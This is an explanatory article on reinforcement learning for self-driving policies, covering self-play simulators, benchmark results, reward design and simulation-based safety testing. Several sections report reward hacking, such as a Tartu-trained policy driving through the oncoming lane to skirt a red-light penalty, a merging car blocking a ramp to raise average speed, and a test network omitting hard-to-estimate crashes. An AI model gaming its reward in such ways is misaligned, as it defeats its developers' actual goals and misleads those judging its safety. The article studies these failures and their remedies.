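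### Gigaflow and self-play

Self-play avoids the problem of traffic that can't react, because copies of the policy drive the other vehicles too. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), with a simulator called Gigaflow. Their policy trained without human driving data, on variations of eight synthetic maps with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine, more than three and a half times as far as Waymo's driverless fleet had driven by June 2026.

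Gigaflow gives each road user a random size and random reward weights, so that the policy doesn't learn to drive only among cars that behave identically. Some drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the car it is driving but not those of other cars, so it has to allow for the possibility that the car ahead is reckless. The simulator also causes up to 5% of drivers to be occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% to brake for no reason.

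The policy learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL method. The cars drive for a while under the current policy, and a critic network predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. PPO limits how much one update can change these probabilities, since a big change based on one batch of driving can ruin a working policy. Most driving is uneventful and the policy learns little from it, so the researchers discarded about 80% of the steps, keeping those where the outcome differed most from the prediction.

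The rewards look surprisingly lax about collisions. A car earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint, and even the most cautious cars lose only 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second. If later rewards don't count, the reasoning in the parked van example implies that a car should accept up to a one in five chance of such a collision when it has no safer way to reach a waypoint. The policy crashes far less often than that because it can usually reach the waypoint through skilful driving, without taking such a risk.

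Discounting future rewards encourages a car to run a long red light, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at 10 seconds during training. They report that the trained policy still waits at longer red lights, apparently because it has no memory of how long it has been waiting.

The Apple team then tested the policy, without further training, on three public benchmarks built by other groups. One of them, Waymax, uses 44,097 eight-second scenes that start from Waymo's recordings, with simple rule-based drivers in the other cars. Gigaflow's policy collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for the best imitation-trained policy and 6.50% for an older RL method. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the results for the other policies came from an earlier paper and the Apple team had since applied a fix to Waymax's simulated drivers, but this alone is unlikely to explain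 a tenfold difference.

The researchers also reviewed each of the policy's 187 collisions. In 104 of them, a simulated driver did something the policy couldn't have avoided, such as swerving into the car. Another 78 scenes began with the car already overlapping something, usually a pedestrian. That left five collisions that the policy caused and could have avoided. The researchers were judging their own policy, though they published videos of every collision so that others could check their judgments.

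### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a separate test, Gigaflow's simulated cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. A per-car comparison should count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which lowers the human figure to about 490,000 kilometres. Gigaflow's average is about six times that distance, but this does not establish that its policy is six times safer than a human driver.

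The simulated test was much easier than real driving. Each simulated world held 50 cars, all running the same policy on a cautious setting. Every vehicle was at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, which rules out pedestrians and ordinary bicycles. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement that they had used in training, and let the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. They also gave the policy slightly enlarged dimensions for each car it controlled, which added a safety margin. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so it could not misidentify what was around it, as Uber's test car did with a pedestrian in Tempe.

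The policy had five avoidable collisions in Waymax's 44,097 scenes, which add up to about 98 hours of driving. That is one every 20 hours, whereas the same policy had gone 17.5 years between incidents among copies of itself. Waymax scenes are short and often busy, so one in 20 hours isn't a fair estimate for ordinary driving either. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the 17.5-year result mainly as evidence that Gigaflow can simulate traffic without constant pile-ups, which is a reasonable use for it.

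### Self-play against rules and imitation

Other groups have since reproduced the broad result. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) describes a much smaller policy, trained for a day on one GPU using scenes from Waymo's public dataset. In 10,000 new scenes, an average of 0.44% of the cars collided. The leading imitation models of traffic collided in 5 to 6% of scenes, although their designers built them to resemble human traffic, not to avoid crashes. According to the paper, RL-trained drivers in general still cover far less distance between crashes than humans do.

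The vehicle-software company Applied Intuition reports the highest scores so far on two planning benchmarks. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) used no recorded driving. They filled real maps with roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and a mixture of learned and rule-based drivers. On nuPlan, a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort into a score out of 100, their policy scored 94.2. Gigaflow's policy scored 93.8, the best planner made only of hand-written rules scored 92.3, and the best trained only by imitation scored 85.4.

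Hand-written rules therefore perform much closer to RL than imitation does, at least in ordinary traffic. The nuPlan score also can't show that a policy drives better than people. When Wu and colleagues had the car repeat the human driver's actions, it scored only 82. The simulated traffic no longer behaved as the real traffic had, so sensible human choices led to collisions.

The gap is wider on InterPlan, which adds construction zones, accident sites and similar complications to nuPlan scenes. TerraZero's policy scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best rule-based planner and 37.0 for the best imitation-trained one. This is encouraging, given how often Waymo's cars have driven into construction zones. But Wu and colleagues trained their policy on the same kinds of situation, so the test doesn't measure how it would handle a hazard nobody had thought to simulate. Another policy trained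 with PPO scored 42.1 on InterPlan, almost the same as a standard rule-based planner. The choice of training scenes seems to matter at least as much as using RL.

### Adding some human driving back

Self-play can produce driving that works among copies of the policy but confuses people. If the reward is only for reaching a destination safely, a car might learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow discourages such habits with a nine-term reward. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a very simple reward (+1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road) and a small amount of human driving data.

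They first trained an imitation policy on as little as 30 minutes of recordings and froze it. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty that grew the more its choices differed from the frozen policy's. The penalty applies in every situation the new policy encounters, including those that no human recorded. The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed human movements.

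| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (a model called SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to the training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often. If no scene involved both failures, the share of scenes with either one fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%, and the imitation model's share was also 2.7%. Comparing only collision rates therefore overstates the improvement.

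The reduction in severity is more impressive. Among the at-fault collisions of the policy trained by self-play alone, 23% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for the policy with human data. The number of these severe collisions fell from about 50 to about one, probably mainly because the policy with human data drove more slowly. It took 64 steps on average to finish a trip, while the pure self-play policy took 38, because discounting rewards a car for arriving as early as possible. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, though, the policies with human data still had at-fault collision rates of 2.1 to 2.8%.

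The human influence can also come from a large model of human traffic. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded its policy for actions to which such a model assigned a high probability. The policy scored 0.741 on Waymo's measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. It also collided and left the road less often than the imitation models. Training with a much weaker model of human traffic gave almost the same result, which suggests that the method needs only a rough model of how people drive.

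However, realism scores are a poor guide to safety. Chang and colleagues point out that a car scores lower for driving safely straight on if the recorded driver turned into a car park. If sensor errors make two recorded vehicles appear to collide, a model that repeats the collision scores higher.

### Cameras, language models and a real car

In the experiments so far, the policy received a list of nearby objects. A real car has to work from its sensors, and RL with camera images is extremely slow because a large network must process every frame. Rowe and colleagues therefore used RL only for a small "teacher" policy that was given the position of every object. A larger, camera-based student then drove in simplified simulated scenes and learned to copy the path the teacher would have taken from each situation the student reached. Finally, the researchers adapted the student's image processing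 to real photographs. As with the distilled models described earlier, the policy that would go into a car is a copy of the RL-trained one.

The student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from photographs, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. The gap was much larger with a simpler version of the network, at 33.2 to 20.7. But imitation scored 38.1, close to the better student, when its training data included simulated examples of recovering from errors. Imitation with this extra data also scored higher than the student on another benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, by 54.7 to 50.1. Some of the weakness of imitation therefore comes from the recordings, and engineers can partly correct it without RL.

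The student also scored well below the imitation-trained car in HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash (21.6 against 32.5). Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained car often escaped by driving fast, while the student gave way and got stuck. Across the whole test, the student's average collision speed was 1.95 metres per second, against 5.27 for the other car. At those speeds it has about a seventh of the kinetic energy, so a safety assessor might well prefer it despite its lower score.

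*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which combines RL with models that interpret images and language, found a similar trade-off between how often a policy crashes and how hard. Its policy averaged 0.20 collisions per test drive, with an average collision speed of 0.7 km/h, while a rival RL policy averaged 0.13 collisions at 4.6 km/h. Neither is close to ready for the road, since even the better one completed only half of its routes.

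There is very little evidence from real vehicles. Apart from Wayve's early lane-following car, the most relevant test is in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The paper starts with a large model that turns camera images and text into driving actions, and trains it further based on its failures. The test used a full-size car on a closed track, where a pedestrian dummy emerged into the car's path. The original model got past the dummy without the safety driver having to brake in one of five attempts, compared with four of five for a version with extra open-loop training and two of five for a version with closed-loop training, the family of methods that includes RL. None of the three versions brought the car to a complete stop.

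Five attempts per version are too few for firm conclusions. If the open-loop training had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in ten. The closed-loop version's extra success is no evidence of improvement. The researchers suspect that its training concentrated too much on the first point of the planned path and neglected the rest. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to assume that closed-loop training in simulation will carry over to a real car.

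### Practice or reward

RL adds both closed-loop practice and a reward to ordinary imitation. An experiment that adds them together can't show which one reduced the crashes. The Waymo study helps separate their effects because its policies used the same recordings and were tested the same way. On the hardest scenes, MGAIL, which includes closed-loop practice but no collision penalty, had 27% fewer failures than behaviour cloning. BC-SAC, which adds the penalty, had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL. Both practice and reward seem to help, although the methods also differ in other details.

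Rowe and colleagues isolated the effect of practice more directly with their simpler network. It scored 18.6 on HUGSIM after learning only by copying, and 30.1 when it practised driving under the teacher's guidance. Self-play, in which it also controlled all the other cars, raised the score to 33.2, so most of the improvement came from practice itself. *DriveZero* (2026) casts further doubt on whether self-play is essential. It compared self-play with RL in which only one car was learning, and found no consistent advantage for self-play even with twice as many training updates.

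Which method looks best also depends on the traffic in the test. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy against replayed human traffic, its at-fault collision rate in such traffic was 0.2 to 0.3%, lower than any in the table above. The rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2% when copies of the policy drove the other cars. A company could therefore get an excellent result by testing its policy in the same kind of traffic it had trained in, so a safety case would need to report results in traffic that the policy had not trained in.

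These experiments are good evidence that RL can reduce simulated crashes compared with imitation from the same data, but they are much too short to show that a policy crashes rarely enough for public roads. An American driver averaging 40 km/h would drive about 12,000 hours between police-reported crashes. If a policy drove all 98 hours of Waymax without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate, by the rule of three, would be one every 33 hours. Even if those hours were typical of real driving, the policy could still crash more than 300 times as often as a human.

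## How reinforcement-learned drivers fail in tests

A policy trained by RL can crash because it has had too little training, which more training may fix, or because the reward encouraged the wrong behaviour, which more training may make worse. Overall crash rates don't separate these causes, so researchers have examined individual failures and the reward formulas. Some of the faults they found also affect imitation-trained policies and planners built from hand-written rules.

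### How much risk a reward accepts

Suppose a car earns R for finishing a trip, loses K if it crashes, and gets nothing for staying parked. If the chance of a crash is q, setting off has an expected reward of (1 − q)R − qK. That beats staying parked whenever

q < R / (R + K)

With the +1 and −1 reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used, the break-even risk is 50%. This threshold matters when the safe way to reach the goal is slow or when no safe way exists.

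Knox, Allievi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this problem in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving and could calculate total rewards for nine of them. For those nine, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

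Knox and colleagues also converted each reward's break-even risk into a distance between crashes. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

If a 5-kilometre trip earns 1 point and any crash happens halfway, the break-even distance between crashes is 5 × (K + 0.5) kilometres, where K is the crash penalty in points. With a penalty of 1, the driver breaks even when it crashes every 7.5 kilometres. Raising the break-even distance to the American average of about one crashed vehicle every 490,000 kilometres would take a penalty of about 98,000.

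With a penalty that large, a policy would learn to stay parked, because it crashes constantly early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty to its proper value as the driving improves.

Most of the flawed rewards seem to have come from trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward formula until the car drove acceptably. Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded driving habits instead of outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

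These were research projects, and companies may well do better, but outsiders can't check while companies keep their reward formulas secret. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that safety standards don't define safety in a form usable in a reward function. These standards include ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and SOTIF, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed.

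The break-even check also works on a rule-based planner that uses a cost formula to choose between paths, because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. A policy trained purely by imitation has no such formula. Its tolerance for risk comes from the recorded drivers and from errors in copying them, so an assessor can only estimate it by testing.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a clear example in which simulated cars join a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time,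 because the car on the ramp was stuck.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in driving and three unrelated tasks. Five led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly when the network reached a certain size. A developer therefore can't assume a reward that worked for a small policy will be safe for a larger one.

### The Tartu replication

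*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), released by the University of Tartu in Estonia in August 2026, gives a much fuller account of a driving policy's failures. The researchers tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, aiming eventually to drive a real car in Tartu. They trained by self-play on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, for eight to ten days on one GPU. Their main policy had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and learned from 57 years of simulated driving.

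The Tartu policy had a driving score of 29 out of 100 on a set of test routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy. The score combines the share of the route completed with a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The Tartu policy covered 84% of its routes, so most of the shortfall came from infractions. Yet across three sets of CARLA routes, it hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did, so a safety case based only on those collisions would have missed nearly all of the difference between the two policies.

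Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the policy's red-light violations and found that about 16% were reward hacking. The training simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy had learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go round the end of the line and run the light without a penalty.

The other 84% of red-light violations were less alarming because the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red, but the training reward penalised only touching the line while the light was red.

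The researchers also watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations:

| What the car did | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Drove on with no other vehicle there, or none it had to interact with | 62% |
| Gave way to another vehicle, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% |
| Failed to stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Many of these violations occurred because the researchers chose not to penalize the policy for failing to stop at stop signs, which the Tartu map doesn't distinguish from the much more common give-way signs. The score of 29 therefore makes the policy look more dangerous than it was. But the car still failed dangerously at stop signs about 16 times and evaded about 18 red lights by driving through the oncoming lane.

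The reward also penalised crashes too lightly. Reaching a waypoint added 0.25, and a collision at 10 metres per second subtracted 2 on the most cautious setting. Ignoring the smaller terms and any later rewards, a car one waypoint from its goal would increase its expected reward by driving on whenever the risk of such a crash was below 0.25/2.25, or about 11%.

Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, but they haven't reported testing it. Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran red lights, although its traffic-light reward was very similar as far as they can tell. A policy won't necessarily exploit a gap in its reward, so one policy's good behavior doesn't show that the reward has no gap.

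A driver trained by imitation would be unlikely to use the oncoming lane to get round a red light, since few recorded drivers do so. A rule-based planner that always follows the centre of its lane wouldn't do it either. It considers only a handful of paths, which limits how far it can exploit a bad formula.

### Benchmark scores as rewards

Researchers often use a benchmark score as the reward because they already treat it as a measure of good driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used RL to raise the score of an imitation-trained planner's paths from 0.784 to 0.809. But in closed-loop simulation, the planner's success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1%, and its at-fault collision rate rose from 7.8% to 12.2%.

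The planner follows each plan for only about half a second before making a new one, but the score covers the whole plan and barely changes if the plan starts too fast. Speeding up the first part of recorded human paths by 1 metre per second changed the score by less than 0.001 on average. After imitation, the planner began each plan about 0.64 metres per second above the car's current speed, and after RL the excess was 0.70. In closed-loop driving, each new plan adds this excess again, so the car gradually speeds up.

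Zhu and colleagues then based the reward on the driving that resulted from repeated replanning, which raised the success rate to 94.4%. Adding a term that kept initial speed changes close to the human range brought it to 95.2%, with at-fault collisions in 1.9% of events.

The mechanism is convincing, but how much harm it does is uncertain. The test had only 90 events of four seconds each, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed there, and the drop from 84.4% to 78.1% is about six events. On a public benchmark with 180 events, the flawed reward slightly improved closed-loop success, from 88.3% to 89.6%.

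In the same study, the planner also learned a shortcut from imitation. It slowed down when the car's current acceleration showed that the human driver had started to brake, rather than in response to the scene ahead. Zhu and colleagues countered this by hiding the acceleration in half of the training examples and adding noise to it in the rest.

Researchers can sometimes find gaps in a score before training on it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks a planned path only at three and five seconds, so the path could wander in between. The researchers added checks at one, two and four seconds for training. Separate measures can also reveal hacking after training. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early model of simulated drivers did well on a speed objective even though most of the cars it steered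 had stalled. This became obvious once the researchers counted stationary cars.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A more general remedy is to keep the policy near behaviour that people already understand. Average speed is a good guide to journey times among ordinary drivers, but not when a car blocks the ramp, which ordinary drivers hardly ever do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore trains a policy to maximise

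J(π) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

J(π) is the expected return under the imperfect reward. μ_π describes how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, and μ_base is the same measure for a baseline policy, here a model of human driving. The χ² term measures the difference between μ_π and μ_base, and it grows quickly when the policy does things that the baseline almost never does. The weight λ should be larger when the imperfect reward is less closely correlated with the true one.

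In a traffic simulation similar to Pan and colleagues', training on average speed alone made total commute time about 25 times as long as the baseline. Adding the penalty brought it down to about half the baseline. This result is impressive, but it uses the penalty strength that worked best on the true objective, which a developer may have no way to measure.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the imperfect reward. This gave better worst-case results than the earlier method across several simulated tasks. But the protection doesn't extend to situations the baseline never visits, because the true reward could be anything there. This matters for driving because an emergency may require the car to do something that ordinary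 drivers almost never do.

### Unfamiliar situations

A neural network outputs an action even in situations unlike any in its training, where practice has never corrected its mistakes. Self-play creates many strange situations, but only ones the simulator can produce. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn even though it had enough room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were too different from those on the Tartu map.

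Earlier versions of the policy made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator, because cars there respond differently to steering and acceleration than they did in training. Randomly varying each car's response by up to 10% during training was crucial to fixing this. This is easy to do, but it only helps with differences that engineers think to vary.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give scores for different kinds of planner on nuPlan's mostly routine scenes and on InterPlan's unusual ones:

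| Planner | nuPlan | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 92.1 | 41.7 |
| Imitation | 82.8 | 25.8 |
| RL by self-play | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| Rules, with the RL policy as a fallback | 92.5 | 43.2 |

Every planner did much worse in unusual scenes, so this fault isn't specific to RL. The imitation-trained planner lost the most points. The RL policy lost the fewest, partly because its routine driving was already poor.

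The combined planner in the last row drives by rules unless all the rule-based candidate plans score zero, for example because each would cause a collision or make no progress. The RL policy then proposes actions, and the planner checks them over a one-second forecast. On InterPlan, the combined planner's collision score was 97.5 out of 100, compared with 91.3 for the rules alone and 90.0 for the RL policy alone. Its overall score barely improved, so combining the two mostly made the car safer without making it much better at handling the scenes.

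Training on difficult scenes also helps, but less reliably for imitation alone. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the hardest 1% of Waymo's scenes, behaviour cloning did significantly worse than with the full dataset, while BC-SAC, which also learns from a collision penalty, still performed well.

### Conventions that only copies share

Two cars meeting at a junction can avoid a crash if either one waits. A reward that only penalises collisions doesn't favour the car that has priority, so self-play can settle on any convention for who waits that works among copies of the policy.

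Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a give-way line on a side road, with the policy driving both. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter. A human driver on either road would expect the main-road car to go first.

At crosswalks, the policy stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. Passing behind works well in a simulator where pedestrians follow fixed paths, but a real pedestrian may stop or turn back.

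Distelzweig and colleagues measured how much a policy trained by self-play depends on other cars driving the way it does. Its at-fault collision rate was close to zero among copies of itself, but about ten times higher when a standard rule-based model drove the other cars. Training for up to 100 billion steps didn't close the gap. The next table shows overall scores out of 100 on 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, with different kinds of traffic.

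| Planner | Traffic: RL policy | Traffic: rule-based model | Traffic: recorded humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL by self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Hand-written rules | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Imitation | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| Rules, with the RL policy as a fallback | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 |

The RL policy lost a third of its score when recorded humans replaced the copies, while the imitation-trained planner improved. But the rule-based planner also lost nearly a third, so some of the drop must come from the recorded traffic being harder, perhaps because it doesn't react. The RL policy still scored slightly higher than the imitation-trained planner among recorded humans. The rule-based planner follows the conventions its engineers wrote down, but it can't change lanes and often fails to reach its goal.

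Adding a little human driving data is the most promising remedy so far. With it, Cornelisse and colleagues' policy had fewer at-fault collisions, kept longer following distances, cut in less and gave way at junctions. Its average distance from the recorded human's position fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the road and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. Chang and colleagues found that once a model of human driving guided their policy, they could remove the reward for reaching the goal, and with it an incentive to race there, without losing performance.

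None of this shows that people would understand the car. Recorded humans can't respond to the car by hesitating, waving or losing patience, and Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their results apply to real roads.

### Reckless and hostile traffic

In an adversarial test, other road users try to make the policy fail. The result means little unless the crash is avoidable, since any driver could crash if a car swerved head-on into their lane at the last moment. HUGSIM's most extreme scenes are adversarial tests, and Rowe and colleagues' student policy lost points in them by giving way and getting stuck.

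Cautious traffic can be harder for a driving policy than aggressive traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained simulated drivers with aggressive, normal and cautious styles by changing the weights in their reward. On the difficult scenes, the self-play policy scored 58.4 among aggressive drivers, 54.1 among normal ones and 44.3 among cautious ones. The rule-based and imitation-trained planners also did worst in cautious traffic, where hesitant cars can block the way. But the aggressive drivers were trying to reach their own destinations, not searching for the policy's weak points, so a good score among them is weak evidence of how the policy would handle deliberate attacks.

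The Tartu training runs show that one reckless driver makes a collision much more likely. Each simulated car had a random weight between 0 and 1 on its collision penalty. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a weight below 0.1, although only 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The other car's penalty weight made little difference, which suggests that a cautious policy has limited ability to avoid collisions with a reckless driver.

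The usual remedy is to include reckless drivers in training, as Gigaflow did. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this highly effective but note that it took an enormous amount of simulated driving and that engineers must still choose which kinds of driver to include. Their own combination of rules and RL scored 64.0 in aggressive traffic, compared with 58.4 for the RL policy, 34.9 for imitation and 34.0 for the rules alone.

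A company that trains an adversary against one release of a driving policy would need to train it again for the next. Retraining the policy can change where it fails, so the old adversary might miss the new failures and make the new release look safer than it is.

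## Simulation as a way to test a finished driving system

Waymo reported in August 2026 that its automated critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. A company could drive a new release for a billion simulated miles before anyone rode in it, but those miles are evidence about real driving only if the same software would have done the same thing on the road and the people around it would have reacted the same way. To estimate a crash rate, the tester also needs to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

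### Replayed and reactive traffic

A log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements, is accurate as long as the simulated car drives as the original car did. When it drives differently, the replay can produce false collisions, as in the BC-SAC tests when the simulated car slowed down and the replayed car behind ran into it. Replay can also hide danger, because if the simulated car stops for no reason, no replayed driver will swerve into another lane to avoid it.

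Closed-loop simulation avoids these errors by letting the other road users react, but their reactions have to be realistic. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed judging simulated drivers by how well they can be used to rank planners (driving software). They tested 64 planners among four versions of learned traffic. The planners ranked in nearly the same order in all four, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match), and their average scores differed by only about 0.4 to 1.0 between versions. Between learned traffic and log replay, the rank correlations were about 0.85 to 0.87, but the average scores differed by about 10.

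Simulators built in similar ways can therefore agree closely with each other without being right. The planners' ranking was also much more consistent than their scores. A consistent ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two releases, but a safety case needs the actual crash rate. The experiment can't show which simulator was closest to reality, because Peng and colleagues had no real-world results and used replay as their reference.

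### Chosen scenarios and ordinary traffic

A tester can choose difficult scenarios or sample from ordinary traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing both, and *Part II* applies both to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system.

One scenario test covers 14 driving skills. To test how the car handles a vehicle that cuts in, the test's developers calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each of 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset, then sampled most heavily from the riskiest avoidable cases. The car ran each case three times and failed the skill if it collided even once. Autoware failed eight of the 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, but collided in only 2.6% of runs when turning left across traffic.

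These results help engineers decide what to fix, but they don't give a crash rate, because the testers chose hard cases. To get one, Liu and colleagues ran the car in continuous simulated traffic for about 3,500 laps of a virtual test town and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that nobody had designed a scenario to find. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

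*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 review of testing methods, criticizes some studies for reporting failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous, which avoids estimating how often scenarios occur. But this measure gives a daily event the same weight as one that almost never happens, so it can't replace a crash rate.

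### Making crashes frequent, then correcting for it

Good drivers rarely crash in realistic simulated traffic either. An event with probability *p* takes about 1/*p* samples to see once, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) explains. Importance sampling reduces this cost by making dangerous events more frequent and giving each resulting crash less weight. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of trip *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimate from *n* test trips is

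P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [1 if trip *i* ends in a crash, otherwise 0] × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the policy crashes on 2% of those trips and on no others. Its crash probability is 2 in 10 million per trip, so seeing 50 crashes would take about 250 million ordinary trips. The tester instead makes the cut-in happen on half of all trips. This makes cut-ins 50,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. After 5,000 trips, the tester has seen about 2,500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The estimated crash probability is 50 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 5,000, which is again 2 in 10 million.

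The estimated crash rate depends on how often drivers are assumed to cut in dangerously. If real drivers do so once in 20,000 trips, the true rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

The method is right on average, but a single estimate can also be badly wrong if the policy has a failure that the tester didn't think of. Suppose the policy also crashes into a stopped lorry on one ordinary trip in 10 million, which raises its true crash probability to 3 in 10 million. The 5,000 test trips have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including such a crash, so the estimate will almost always be a third too low. If one did occur, it would count as about two crashes and make the estimate more than 1,000 times too high.

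### Dense reinforcement learning

Choosing which events to make more frequent is much harder in real traffic, where many vehicles can each do many things at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, March 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose these events. They used RL to control the surrounding traffic, not to train the car under test.

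Most of the time, the surrounding vehicles follow patterns learned from recorded human driving. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move. The network's reward penalises crashes that carry large weights, because a few such crashes can make the whole estimate unreliable.

Ordinary RL failed to learn to provoke crashes because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Dense RL discards the moments when the other vehicles' actions make little difference to the risk of a crash, and links the rest together. This usually removed more than 99% of the time steps. The table shows how many simulated tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

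| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with dense RL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold because crashes with unequal weights each provide less information. It took about 290 of them to reach the precision that 30 ordinary crashes would have given.

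The testing program can also hack its reward. When the network learned only from traffic it controlled, it underestimated the crash rate. If it stopped provoking a certain kind of crash, that kind disappeared from its training data, and it could improve its reward by leaving out crashes that were hard to estimate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy that made hostile moves 1% of the time.

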